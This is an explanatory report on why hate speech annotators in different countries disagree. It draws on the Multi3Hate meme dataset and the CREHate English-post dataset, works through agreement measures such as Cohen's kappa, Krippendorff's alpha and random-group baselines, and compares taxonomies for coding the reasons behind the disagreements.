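# Why annotators in different countries disagree about hate speech: the causes, how they are coded and how much each weighs

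## What annotators are asked to judge

Hate speech annotators look at posts, images or videos and mark which ones are hate speech. Platforms and researchers use these labels to train moderation software and to check how well it performs. Annotators often disagree, partly along national lines. The reasons include different sensitivities about minorities, historical memory and mistranslation.

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2025) showed people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China a meme whose caption, in the English original, reads "just in time for new year in cologne". The caption was in the local language in each country. Germany was the only country where the majority called the meme hate speech. The caption contains no slur and names no group, so readers may think it is about a party unless they know that on New Year's Eve 2015 Cologne recorded about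 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and that the night set off a controversy over Germany's refugee policy. Readers who know this can take the joke as an attack on refugees.

### What the labels are for

Annotators are people who label memes or posts, for example as "hate speech" or "non-hate speech". Developers use thousands of these labels to train a model and hold others back to test how often the model's answers match them. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, a Facebook project, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) gave the usual reason for automating the job, which is that the internet has too much content for people to inspect every item.

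In June 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of the content review at Meta, Facebook's parent company. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that in November, Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. Both claims depend on posts having a correct label, since nobody can count mistakes without one. If Germans and Americans would label a post differently, the number of mistakes depends on whose label the tester used.

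The labels in Multi3Hate come from people, but models have also begun to do the labelling. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), three vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, assigned the hate labels to a collection of memes. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), an audit of online hate in three languages in Singapore, reports that language models used as labellers also differ on how much hate exists.

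### Why memes are hard to label

Broadly, a meme is any joke, picture or phrase that spreads online as people copy and alter it. Multi3Hate covers one familiar type, a picture with a short caption at the top, the bottom or both. Users keep the same picture as a template and write new captions for it.

Memes are difficult to judge because neither the picture nor the words need be offensive alone. Kiela and colleagues give the example of "love the way you smell today", which is harmless by itself but mean over a photograph of a skunk. To turn this into a test, they looked for a "benign confounder" for each hateful meme in their dataset, a minimal change to the picture or the words that makes the meme harmless. Replacing the skunk with roses, for example, removes the insult. If changing either the picture or the words can change the label, a person or a program has to read both together to label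 the meme correctly.

The combined meaning also depends on context outside the image, as in the Cologne case. Das NETTZ (2024), a German organisation that works against online hate, notes in a brief on memes that they leave wide room for interpretation, especially when they are ironic or deal with complicated politics. People can disagree about whether a meme criticises a political attitude or demeans a group, and sometimes members of that group disagree among themselves. The audience may also miss a discriminatory message that the sender intended. Such differences in interpretation can arise within one country, and they will account for some of the disagreement between countries.

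### The definition

Bui and colleagues showed all annotators the same definition of hate speech, with examples, in their native language. The definition came from the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, a public information page. It covers any communication, in speech, writing or behaviour, that attacks a person or group for who they are, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them on that basis. The grounds include religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, and the list is open-ended. Images, cartoons and memes can also be hate speech.

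According to the United Nations page, its definition of hate speech has no legal force and is broader than the incitement that international human rights law prohibits, and no universal legal definition exists. The UN definition excludes communication about states, their symbols and their officials, and about religious leaders and tenets of faith.

These exclusions are hard to apply to jokes. A meme about China may be aimed at the government, which the page leaves out, or at Chinese people, whom it covers. A meme about Islam may mock a doctrine or the people who hold it. The definition depends on the target, which a meme seldom states, so two annotators who fully accept the definition can still label the same meme differently.

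The word "pejorative" in the UN definition also leaves a lot to interpretation. An annotator has to decide how contemptuous a joke about a nationality must be before it is pejorative, and social norms can be expected to differ on such judgements. Facebook's definition, which Kiela and colleagues used, is narrower. It requires an attack on people based on a protected characteristic, and an attack means violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation. Mocking a hate crime also counts. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a dataset of Arabic memes, uses a similar list of protected characteristics and labels content "not hateful" if it is rude or insulting but has no protected target.

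Facebook AI wanted a clear and specific definition so that decisions would be "actionable", and Kiela and colleagues trained annotators to apply it to memes. The annotators had four hours of training, then three pilot rounds with feedback. Experts settled serious disagreements, and memes they could not agree on were dropped from the dataset. Even so, the team described agreement between annotators as moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (a score corrected for chance) of 68.4 out of 100. When a new set of trained annotators labelled the final test set, they matched the official labels 84.7% of the time.

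Multi3Hate, by contrast, was designed to measure cultural differences. Training annotators towards one answer and discarding the memes they cannot agree on would remove much of that difference. Bui and colleagues gave their annotators the definition and the examples, and let the majority in each country decide.

### How Bui and colleagues built the set

The team posted the paper in November 2024 and published it at NAACL, a major conference on language technology, in 2025. Its central idea is the parallel meme, which pairs the same image with the same caption translated into several languages, so that annotators in each country judge matched content.

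The authors first settled on five sociopolitical categories likely to bring out cultural differences, and divided them into 15 topics.

| Category | Topics |
|---|---|
| Religion | Christianity, Islam, Judaism |
| Nationality | Germany, United States, Mexico, China, India |
| Ethnicity | Asian, Black, Middle Eastern, White |
| LGBTQ+ | Transgender |
| Political issues | Law enforcement, feminism |

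They then took templates from a public website where users add captions to one another's templates. For each topic, they chose keywords, such as "german" for Germany, and matched them against template names. They kept the three matching templates with the most user captions, for a total of 45.

Next the team kept only captions that were in English and free of wordplay, because puns rarely survive translation. They also removed any meme whose words alone settled whether it was hateful, since a model could then get the right answer without looking at the image. This left 450 captions. The team translated them into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin with Google Translate, had native speakers correct the translations in two rounds, and laid each new caption over the original image.

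For pre-annotation, the team then divided the memes evenly among the five countries, collected two labels per meme, and used the results to adjust the mix so that hateful and harmless memes would be roughly balanced. The final set has 300 memes, each in five languages, for a total of 1,500 versions.

### Who the annotators were and how their votes became labels

Bui and colleagues hired 445 annotators through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and balanced the numbers of men and women. Annotators had to be native speakers of the language, be nationals of the target country, have spent most of their lives there and still live there. They also had to describe themselves as monocultural, meaning they belonged only to that country's culture. For India and China, the team ran out of recruits and relaxed the rule on current residence, so some of those annotators may have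 been living abroad.

The rules exist because the study uses country as a proxy for culture, as earlier cross-cultural research does, since recruiters can check nationality but not culture. Country is a coarse unit, however. India here means native Hindi speakers who use Prolific, which leaves out the hundreds of millions of Indians who grew up with another language. The monocultural rule increases the contrast between countries by excluding people with mixed ties, many of them migrants, whose views are also part of national opinion. The relaxed residence rule may reduce that contrast if living abroad brings people's judgements closer to those of their hosts, though the size of any effect is unknown.

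Each annotator saw the survey and the memes in their own language and chose between "hate speech", "non-hate speech" and "I don't know". The survey included checks for careless answers. Every version of every meme received at least five annotations, so the country labels are based on at least 7,500 judgements.

A meme's country label is the one that most of that country's annotators chose. When a vote tied, the team collected more votes until one side led. Majority voting is standard practice and gives a single answer that is easy to compare across countries, but it hides the margin. A meme that all five German annotators call hateful gets the same label as one that only three of the five call hateful, even though one changed vote would have reversed the second result.

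Two countries can end up with different labels for the same meme even when people in both are equally likely to call it hateful. Suppose 60% of people in each country would do so. A random panel of five will produce a "hate speech" majority about 68% of the time, so two such panels, one from each country, will end up with different labels about 43% of the time. If the share is 90% in both countries, the labels will differ less than 2% of the time. A conflict between two country labels is therefore good evidence of a national difference when both panels were nearly unanimous, but weak evidence when both were split.

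### Choices that affect every later result

All the memes come from one site and began as English captions. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, object that this limits how much native culture the set can capture, however good the translation. Annotators in Mexico or India are judging jokes written for an English-reading audience, and hateful memes that circulate only in Hindi or Mandarin are left out. Wang, Ren and colleagues instead test models on memes from six language communities, but the two sets differ less than they suggest, because they credit their German memes to the Multi3Hate paper.

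The objection still has some force. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* found that the targets of online hate vary sharply between Singapore's language communities, while the way people frame the hate varies much less. If that holds elsewhere, a list of targets drawn up for English memes will miss some of the targets that matter most locally. Multi3Hate covers Christianity, Islam and Judaism, but not Hinduism, Buddhism or caste. Its nationality topics are the same five countries that supplied the annotators, so one in five of the panels judging those memes is judging memes about its own country.

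Multi3Hate also uses deliberately divisive topics and a balanced set of memes, so it looks nothing like an ordinary feed. Depending on the country, the majority called between 51% and 63% of the memes hateful. Researchers writing for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, judged only 5.3% of the memes in a large collection likely to be discriminatory, and an Arabic dataset that Wang and colleagues use contains 13% hate. People in different countries would presumably agree that most memes in a real feed are harmless, so Multi3Hate's agreement rates, which describe contested material, probably understate how often countries agree on everyday content.

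Finally, each country's annotators judged captions in a different language, such as German in Germany and Hindi in India. No Indian panel labelled the English versions and no American panel labelled the Hindi ones, so a difference between the two countries' labels may come from the people, the wording or both. An earlier dataset, CREHate, avoided this problem by keeping every post in English, but could then compare only English-speaking cultures. Bui and colleagues included Mexico, India and China, and had to rely on their translators to preserve each meme's meaning.

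## How far countries disagree

The simplest way to compare two countries is the agreement rate, the share of items on which both have the same majority label. In ten consecutive memes from the public Multi3Hate labels, the American and Indian majorities both called four hate speech and two harmless, an agreement rate of 60%. They disagreed on the other four. The American majority called one of these hate speech, "Did manual labor today / Reminded me of you", on a template about Mexico. The Indian majority called the other three hate speech, including a picture of Jesus with the caption "yolo? never heard of it" ("yolo" stands for "you only live once").

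Two panels would agree on some memes even if their labels had nothing to do with each other. In these ten, the Americans called 50% hateful and the Indians 70%. With unrelated labels, both would choose "hate speech" for 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of memes and "non-hate speech" for 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, so chance alone would give 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the two panels covered:

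kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

A rate of 60% therefore represents only a fifth of the possible improvement on chance.

### Agreement among several annotators

Kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of annotators and allows for missing labels, which suits online work where different people label different memes. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) sets out the calculation for everything from two observers with complete data to many observers with gaps. For simple categories such as "hate speech" and "non-hate speech", the formula is

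alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose five people in one country judge four memes, and the numbers who vote "hate speech" are 5, 3, 2 and 0. Five people form ten pairs. No pair disagrees about the first or last meme, and six of the ten pairs disagree about each of the middle two, so the average observed disagreement is (0 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.30. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 20 differ. Ten of the labels are "hate speech" and ten are not, so this probability is 10/19, or about 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.53, or about 0.43.

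Bui and colleagues found alphas between 0.39 and 0.47 within their five countries, so the example is close to the real data. When about half of all labels are "hate speech", alphas in that range mean that two people from the same country disagree on somewhat more than a quarter of the memes.

Such scores are normal for this kind of work. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa (another chance-corrected score, for several annotators) of 0.50 on tweets sorted into hate, offensive and neutral. In HateXplain, a widely used English dataset with a similar three-way choice, annotators disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 training posts, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). HateXplain does not separate its annotators by country, so a high rate of disagreement is not by itself evidence that nationality plays a part.

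### Five countries and 300 memes

Annotators in the United States labelled 51% of memes as hate speech, the lowest share of any country, and those in China labelled 63%, the highest. On average, two countries agreed on 74% of memes. The United States agreed with Germany on 78% and with India on 67%, the lowest rate of any pair.

All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes, and four of the five agreed on another 30%. They split three to two on the remaining 26%. If each country had tossed a coin for every meme, all five would have agreed on only about 6%. At least four countries agreed on about three-quarters of the memes, even though Bui and colleagues filled the set with divisive topics.

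### Where Americans and Indians part ways

The 67% agreement rate doesn't show which country's majority called the disputed memes hateful, but the split can be calculated from the published figures. The Indian majority called 60% of the memes hateful and the American majority 51%, so the share that only the Indian majority called hateful must be 9 percentage points larger than the share that only the American majority did. Together these shares make up the 33% on which the countries disagree, so they must be 21% for India and 12% for the United States.

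| Share of all memes | India: hate speech | India: non-hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| **USA: hate speech** | 39% | 12% |
| **USA: non-hate speech** | 21% | 28% |

These shares come from rounded percentages, so each could be off by about a percentage point. They correspond to about 63 of the 300 memes that only the Indian majority called hateful and about 36 that only the American majority did. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen about 1% of the time.

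The Indian and American majorities disagreed on 33% of the memes: 21% were called hateful only by Indians and 12% only by Americans. Indians called more memes hateful overall, but if they had objected to everything Americans did plus some extra memes, the two countries would have disagreed on only 9% of the set. Adjusting how strict a moderation system is for India would not reproduce the Indian labels, because the two majorities often objected to different memes. Some of this two-way disagreement is probably due to chance in who was on each panel.

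Agreement is also low after correcting for chance. With these hate shares, unrelated American and Indian majority labels would match on 0.51 × 0.60 + 0.49 × 0.40 = 50.2% of memes. This gives a kappa of about 0.34, meaning that actual agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For the United States and Germany, kappa is about 0.56. The German hate share barely affects this figure, because the American share is so close to half that chance agreement is about 50% whatever the German share is.

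### The same English posts in five countries

Translation may explain some of these conflicts, but not those in CREHate, which contains only English posts. Lee, Jung and colleagues describe the dataset in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023, presented at NAACL 2024). They collected 1,580 posts and had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label every one.

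The team took 980 of the posts from an existing collection of offensive content that mostly reflects North America. To balance this, they gathered 150 posts from each of the other four countries, using Reddit and the comments under YouTube news videos. They asked local people which groups are often targets of hate in their country and what words people use for them, then searched for those words. The British posts included the word "paki", and the South African ones included "boer".

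As in Multi3Hate, each post received five votes from each country, and the majority vote became that country's label. The 1,061 annotators also received an unusual instruction to label posts "based on your cultural perspectives" and to consider how others of their nationality would see them. Some may therefore have reported what they thought was the national view instead of their own, which could overstate agreement within countries or differences between them.

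Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States all agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on a further 25.5%. Any two countries agreed on an average of 78.8% of posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0%. One post used a slur for Aboriginal Australians while complaining about special treatment. Most annotators in Australia, Britain and South Africa called it hate speech, but most in Singapore and the United States did not.

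Lee and colleagues also tested whether the disagreements between each pair of countries leaned in one direction, as they do between the United States and India. In eight of the ten pairs, annotators in one country were measurably more likely than those in the other to call the same English text hate speech.

Countries agree more in CREHate than in Multi3Hate. This could be because CREHate's countries share a language, because it uses text instead of memes, or because it covers different countries, so the comparison doesn't prove that a shared language increases agreement. CREHate does show that two countries can disagree on a quarter of posts even when none of the posts are translated.

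The panels also differed in recruitment and age. Lee and colleagues recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, in the United States, through a different company in Singapore, and through Prolific in the other three countries. Only 3% of the American annotators were in their twenties, compared with 60% in Singapore and 73% in South Africa. Age may therefore partly explain why American and South African labels differed. It does little to explain why Singapore and South Africa agreed least, because both of those panels were young.

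Singapore and South Africa also had the least agreement among their own annotators, with alphas of 0.344 and 0.351, compared with 0.408 in Australia, 0.425 in Britain and 0.462 in the United States. When a country's annotators are divided, their majority label is less stable, which tends to lower agreement with every other country. This may explain part of the gap between Singapore and South Africa.

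### Cultural distance

Lee and colleagues compared their agreement rates with an index of cultural distance, which estimates how much two countries' norms differ. More distant countries tended to agree less, with a correlation of −0.658. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement falls in a straight line as distance grows.

This correlation is close to a comparison of Singapore with the other four countries, because the four pairs that include Singapore have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, and none of the other six exceeds 0.46. Of the other four countries, South Africa is the closest to Singapore on the index but agrees with it least, contrary to the pattern. Australia and the United States are almost identical on the index, with a distance of 0.015, but Australia agrees most with Britain.

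The ten pairs in this correlation come from only five countries, so an unusual set of labels from one country affects four pairs at once. This makes the reported p-value of 0.039 weaker evidence against chance than it would normally be. The finding fits the idea that culture shapes labels, but we would need a study with many more countries to show that this index can predict disagreement.

### Checking the averages

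Average pairwise agreement can also be calculated from how the five countries split on each item. Five countries form ten pairs. When all five agree, all ten pairs match, so the item scores 1. When they split four to one, the four that agree form six matching pairs, so the item scores 0.6. When they split three to two, the three form three matching pairs and the two form one, which makes four pairs and a score of 0.4.

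In CREHate, all five countries agreed on 56.2% of posts and split four to one on 25.5%, which leaves 18.3% split three to two. Weighting each share by the proportion of country pairs that agree gives 56.2 + 0.6 × 25.5 + 0.4 × 18.3 = 78.8%, the average that Lee and colleagues report.

The same calculation for Multi3Hate gives 44 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 26 = 72.4%, while Bui and colleagues report 74%. Rounding in the three shares can change the result by only about 0.3 points, so it can't explain the gap. The gap is small compared with the differences between country pairs, but it is a reason not to read much into a difference of one or two points in the Multi3Hate average.

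### Comparing countries with random groups

To allow for the luck of who sits on a panel, both research teams asked how often two groups would agree if nationality played no part in forming them. This random-group baseline works as follows in CREHate:

1. For each post, put the 25 labels from all five countries into one pool.
2. Draw two groups of five labels at random, ignoring nationality.
3. Take the majority label in each group and note whether the two match.
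4. Do this for every post and calculate the agreement rate across the whole set.
5. Repeat the process 100,000 times to see how much the rate varies by luck.

Suppose, for example, that all five German annotators call a meme hateful and the 20 annotators from the other four countries do not. Germany then disagrees with each of the others, which makes four of the ten country pairs. A randomly drawn group has a "hate speech" majority only if it includes at least three of the five German votes, which happens less than 4% of the time, so two random groups will almost always agree that the meme is not hateful. If every country had instead split three to two or two to three, regrouping the labels at random would change little, because each national panel would already resemble a random group.

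In Multi3Hate, randomly formed groups of annotators agreed on 79% of memes on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 1.9 points. If nationality made no difference, agreement below about 75%, two standard deviations under the average, would be rare. The United States and India agreed on 67% of memes, more than six standard deviations below the average. The United States and Germany agreed on 78%, only half a standard deviation below, so their disagreement is no greater than random grouping could produce. Across all country pairs, agreement averaged 74%, about 2.6 standard deviations below the average for random groups.

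The CREHate baseline is 81%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, mainly because the dataset has five times as many items. Singapore's agreement with Britain is 5.0 standard deviations below the baseline, and its agreement with South Africa is 8.4 below. Britain's agreement with the United States is 1.8 standard deviations above the baseline, and its agreement with Australia is 3.2 above. Two countries can agree more than the baseline because the random groups include people from all five countries, including Singapore.

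The baseline shows that chance in the choice of annotators cannot fully explain the widest gaps. The rest could come from culture, translation or the kind of people each website recruited. The baseline cannot separate these causes because they all differ along with the country.

### Agreement by subject

National averages can also hide differences between topics, because a country that is strict overall can be lenient on one of them. Two of the ten consecutive Multi3Hate memes were about feminism, one with the caption "If you can't outargue a Man / Just scream about 'Privilege.'" The majority in every country except China called both memes hateful, although China had the highest hate share overall. Two memes are far too few to establish a Chinese view of jokes about feminists.

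Multi3Hate's categories contain few memes, which limits any comparison between them. Only 19 memes concern LGBTQ+ people, for instance, so one meme changes the agreement rate between two countries on that subject by about five percentage points.

CREHate allows a firmer comparison. Countries agreed on 80.5% of its older posts, which are mostly North American, and 76.2% of the posts the team gathered locally. Average agreement was lowest for posts from Australia.

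| Where the posts came from | Average agreement between two countries |
|---|---|
| Existing, mostly North American collection | 80.5% |
| South Africa | 78.5% |
| Singapore | 78.3% |
| Britain | 74.9% |
| Australia | 72.9% |

The difference may be due to the kind of post as well as its local content. Many of the newer posts were comments on political news, while the older collection included posts from extremist websites, where hatred is often easier to recognise.

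Local knowledge seems to matter, since Australians answered "I don't know" about 14% of the time on the South African posts, and South Africans about 4%. Lee and colleagues kept collecting votes until each country had five that were either "hate" or "non-hate", so the "I don't know" answers did not count towards the country labels. An Australian label on a South African post therefore excludes the votes of people who said they could not judge it, but includes those of any who misunderstood it without realising.

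## How reasons for disagreement are coded

Agreement rates show how often two countries differ. To find out why, researchers collect explanations for the disputed items and sort them into categories, a process called coding. Bui and colleagues asked people who knew both countries to explain the disputed memes, and most answers concerned culture. Lee and colleagues read the disputed posts in CREHate themselves and cited sarcasm most often. Much of this difference comes from the two teams' coding methods.

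### From free text to themes

Bui and colleagues looked for reasons only for the United States and India, the two countries that agreed least. They worked in four steps:

1. Seven bicultural informants, people with ties to both countries, explained in their own words why the American and Indian labels differed.
2. One of the authors read the answers and derived 37 codes, each a short keyword for one stated reason.
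3. An annotator hired for the job went through the answers again and reassigned the codes.
4. The team grouped the codes into six themes.

In inductive coding, the coder develops categories while reading the answers. The coder notes a keyword for each new reason, reuses it when the same reason comes up again, and merges keywords that turn out to mean the same thing. In deductive coding, the coder starts with a fixed list of categories and chooses the best match for each answer.

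The inductive approach suits a question that few people have studied. A coder who started from a list made for English tweets would have had no code for a mistranslated Hindi caption, or for an American stereotype that Indians have never heard of. The drawback is that the codes depend on who reads the answers. One reader may count jokes about God and jokes about priests as one reason, and another as two. The number of codes is also slightly uncertain, because the paper reports 37 but its appendix lists 38. Two of the 38 are about nudity, so the author may have counted them as one.

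### The six themes and their shares

The explanations in the middle column below are invented, to show what kind of answer belongs under each theme.

| Theme | An answer that would belong there | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity around minority groups | "People there see this group as one that needs protection." | 53.6%, together with social norms |
| Social norms | "You don't joke about sex in public there." | (included above) |
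| Historical and political context | "Everyone there remembers the riots this refers to." | 31%, together with unknown stereotypes |
| Stereotypes unknown in one country | "Nobody there has heard this cliché about Germans." | (included above) |
| Annotation ambiguity | "You could label this one either way." | 10.3% |
| Language error | "The translated caption means something else." | 5.2% |

The smallest total that gives all four percentages is 97, divided into 52, 30, 10 and 5, which suggests that 97 items were coded. This fits the agreement rate, which implies that the American and Indian majorities disagreed on about 99 memes. If 97 is right, nearly every disputed meme received one theme.

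With 97 items in total, each is worth about one percentage point. Language error would account for five items, so a coder who moved three more into it would raise its share from 5.2% to 8.2%. The larger groups are less sensitive to recoding. Minority sensitivity and social norms together have 52 items, and a coder would have to move four of them elsewhere to bring their combined share below half. A coder would have to move 11 of them to history and unknown stereotypes to make the two combined shares equal.

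The four themes about the two societies add up to 84.6%, though whether all of that is really cultural is a separate question.

### Coding an invented disagreement

Suppose a meme shows an unsmiling man under the caption "German comedy night". Most American annotators call it harmless, while most Indian annotators call it hate speech. An informant writes: "Americans all know the joke that Germans have no sense of humour. Most Indians don't, so they just see a man being insulted for his nationality." The coder notes "stereotype not known in India", which belongs in the category "stereotypes unknown in one country".

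A second invented meme makes fun of a nun at prayer, and the countries disagree about it in the same way. The informant writes: "Americans laugh about religion all the time. In India you don't joke about anyone's faith, and Christians are a small minority, so it feels like picking on them." This answer gives two reasons: that joking about faith is unacceptable, which is a social norm, and that Christians are a minority in India, which concerns sensitivity around minority groups.

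A coder could settle such cases by changing one fact and checking whether the explanation would still hold:

- **Minority sensitivity or social norm?** Imagine the same joke about the country's majority group. If the explanation still works, code it as a social norm.
- **Minority sensitivity or history?** Choose history if the informant names an event, a conflict or a policy that people need to know about to be offended.
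- **Unknown stereotype or language error?** Imagine a perfect translation. If readers would still miss the point, the stereotype is the problem.
- **Ambiguity or a cultural theme?** Choose ambiguity only if people in both countries could easily read the meme either way.
- **Still two themes?** Record both, with the more likely one first. Count the first in the main results and state how many items had a second.

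Under the first rule, the coder assigns the nun meme to social norms, because the informant says that no one's faith should be joked about, which would include Hinduism. The remark about Christians being a minority adds to the offence, so the coder would record it as the second theme.

The last rule follows Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), who coded the reasons annotators disagree about offensive tweets in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*. They allowed several reasons per tweet, treated the first as the most probable, and found that about 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category. If the same were true of the American and Indian disagreements, about 39 of the 97 items would have a second plausible theme. Moving items between minority sensitivity and social norms would not affect the two themes' combined share of 53.6%, but moving an item from social norms to history would reduce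 it.

### A taxonomy based on the text

Sandri and colleagues started with categories from earlier research and added subtypes as they read examples. They ended with four categories and 13 subtypes.

| Category | Subtype | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Sloppy annotation | Noise | A label that is plainly wrong, such as "offensive" for a harmless tweet about art |
| Ambiguity | Analogy | A comparison or metaphor, such as calling Donald Trump "a walking petri dish" |
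| | False assertion | An obviously untrue claim, often ironic, such as "George Floyd cured Covid-19" |
| | Rhetorical question | A question that makes a point and expects no answer |
| | Sarcasm | Words that mean the opposite of what they state |
| | Word play | Puns and altered words, such as "DemocRATS" |
| | Reported speech | Someone else's words, which readers may take for the author's own |
| Missing information | Ungrammatical | Slang, dialect, mixed languages or typing errors |
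| | No context | A "this" or "them" with nothing to show what it refers to |
| | Not complete | A fragment, such as one message taken from a longer thread |
| Subjectivity | Personal bias | A divisive topic on which annotators probably hold opposing views |
| | Swearing | A swear word that offends some readers and means little to others |
| | Threatening | Violent or menacing language that some readers take more seriously than others |

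The team applied this list to 2,574 English tweets about covid-19, American elections and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five crowdworkers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and at least one had disagreed with the rest. A trained linguist coded all the tweets, and a second linguist coded 200 of them. The two linguists' Cohen's kappa was 0.591, which the team describes as moderate agreement.

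Subjectivity was the first reason given for 66% of the disagreements, ambiguity for 20% and missing information for 14%. Only 12 tweets were put down to sloppy annotation. Sandri and colleagues think this is because the dataset's creators had screened out careless workers.

Some of the disagreements coded as subjectivity were probably careless mistakes. A linguist who sees only the tweet and the votes can recognise a mistake when someone marks a harmless remark about art as offensive, but will code a careless vote on a tweet about Donald Trump as personal bias, because it looks just like a considered one. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

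The mix of coded reasons is nearly the same whether one annotator disagreed with the other four or the vote split three to two. Subjectivity accounts for 67% of the four-to-one votes and 66% of the three-to-two votes. The shares of the other categories also barely differ, including carelessness, which one would expect to be more common when only one annotator disagrees.

### The same taxonomy applied to CREHate

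Lee and colleagues used this taxonomy to explain differences between countries. The countries disagreed on 692 of CREHate's 1,580 posts. The team randomly sampled 400 of these, 200 from the older, mostly North American collection and 50 from each of the four sets of local posts. Two authors agreed on how to apply the categories, then coded every post separately. Their kappa was 0.556, close to the linguists' score. They discussed their differences until they agreed on every post.

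| Category | Tweets | CREHate posts |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 66% | 37.5% |
| Ambiguity | 20% | 44.3% |
| Missing information and sloppy annotation | 14% | 18.2% |

Sarcasm was the most common subtype in CREHate, followed by personal bias, swearing and incomplete posts. For example, the coders chose sarcasm for "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" and personal bias for a comment accusing an Irish user of supporting terrorists.

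Ambiguity's lead over subjectivity is less secure than it looks from the percentages. The lead is 27 posts in a sample of 400 (177 against 150). If the two coders' kappa of 0.556 refers to the four main categories, they agreed on roughly 72% of the posts (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.556, where 0.37 is the approximate agreement expected by chance, given the final shares). They would have had to settle the other 28%, about 110 posts, by discussion, and a different outcome for a quarter of those could have put subjectivity first.

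The reasons for disagreement also varied with the source of the posts. Personal bias and missing information were more common among the local posts, while word play and swearing were more common in the older collection. The older posts make up 62% of CREHate but only half of the coded sample, so the overall shares give local posts more weight than they have in the full dataset.

The tweets were all about divisive American subjects, and coders choose "personal bias" as the reason for a disagreement when the subject is divisive. The choice of subjects alone could explain much of the gap between 66% and 37.5%, so the gap does not show that annotators within one country disagree over opinions while annotators in different countries disagree over irony.

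### Why the two methods give different pictures

Ambiguity accounts for 44.3% of the coded disagreements in CREHate but only 10.3% of those between the United States and India in Bui and colleagues' study, mainly because the two teams coded different things. Lee and colleagues looked for a feature of the post that could lead readers to different conclusions, while Bui and colleagues' informants described the two societies.

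Two coding methods can record different reasons for disagreement about the same item, and both can be right. A bicultural informant who read the sarcastic post about gay people and sparkly cards might explain that one country is more protective of gay people than the other, and the coder would file this answer under minority sensitivity. The other method would record the ambiguity created by the sarcasm. Both reasons apply because the sarcasm leaves the meaning open and local attitudes then affect which meaning readers choose.

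Missing information overlaps with the cultural themes in a similar way. In one CREHate post, the writer mockingly asks what married men will do in church after the repeal of "377A", a Singaporean law against sex between men. The coders classed the post as not complete. Singaporeans would understand it without further information, but readers elsewhere might not know what it refers to. A bicultural informant would probably have explained the law, and the coder would then have chosen historical and political context instead.

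Lee and colleagues also link ambiguity to culture. They suggest that sensitivity to sarcasm may vary with the topic and the annotator's background, and that outsiders may miss sarcasm about local matters. The 44.3% is therefore not a measure of how much disagreement is unrelated to culture.

The material also differed. Bui and colleagues had excluded wordplay, so one subtype of ambiguity was unlikely to appear. CREHate's posts were all in English, which ruled out translation errors. The CREHate sample also includes any disagreement among five countries, even between close ones such as Australia and Britain, whereas the six themes come from a single pair of countries with unusually low agreement.

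### Data, task and annotator

Xu and Jurgens propose a more general taxonomy with three sources of disagreement. Data factors include ambiguous language and missing context. Task factors include unclear guidelines, the answer options, the order of the items and fatigue. Annotator factors cover people's individual traits, the groups they come from and their inconsistencies.

The six themes can be matched roughly to both taxonomies. The matches below are approximate, because the categories were made for different purposes.

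| Theme | Nearest subtypes in the tweet taxonomy | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity around minority groups | Personal bias | Annotator |
| Social norms | Personal bias, swearing, threatening | Annotator |
| Historical and political context | No context, not complete | Data and annotator |
| Stereotypes unknown in one country | No context, not complete | Data and annotator |
| Language error | No close match | Data |
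| Annotation ambiguity | All the ambiguity subtypes | Data or task |

History and unknown stereotypes need two sources because only some of the annotators lack the relevant knowledge. Xu and Jurgens allow for such combinations, noting that different social groups can read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways, and that a text may be clear under one set of instructions and unclear under another. For instance, a joke that ridicules a nationality may be harder to judge under the United Nations definition than under Facebook's narrower one.

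Their taxonomy also separates systematic from random variation. If Indian annotators object to a meme because of a widely shared norm, a new Indian panel will probably object too, but it may well reverse a majority that resulted from one person clicking the wrong button. The six themes have no category for random variation. The tweet taxonomy has a category called "sloppy annotation", but it covers only slips that the coder can see.

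Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divide the problem differently, into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. They identified these five sources by reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They keep the sources separate because problems that look alike in the finished labels often need different fixes. For example, a mistranslated caption needs a new translation and new votes, an unclear definition needs better instructions, and a difference in norms may leave nothing to fix.

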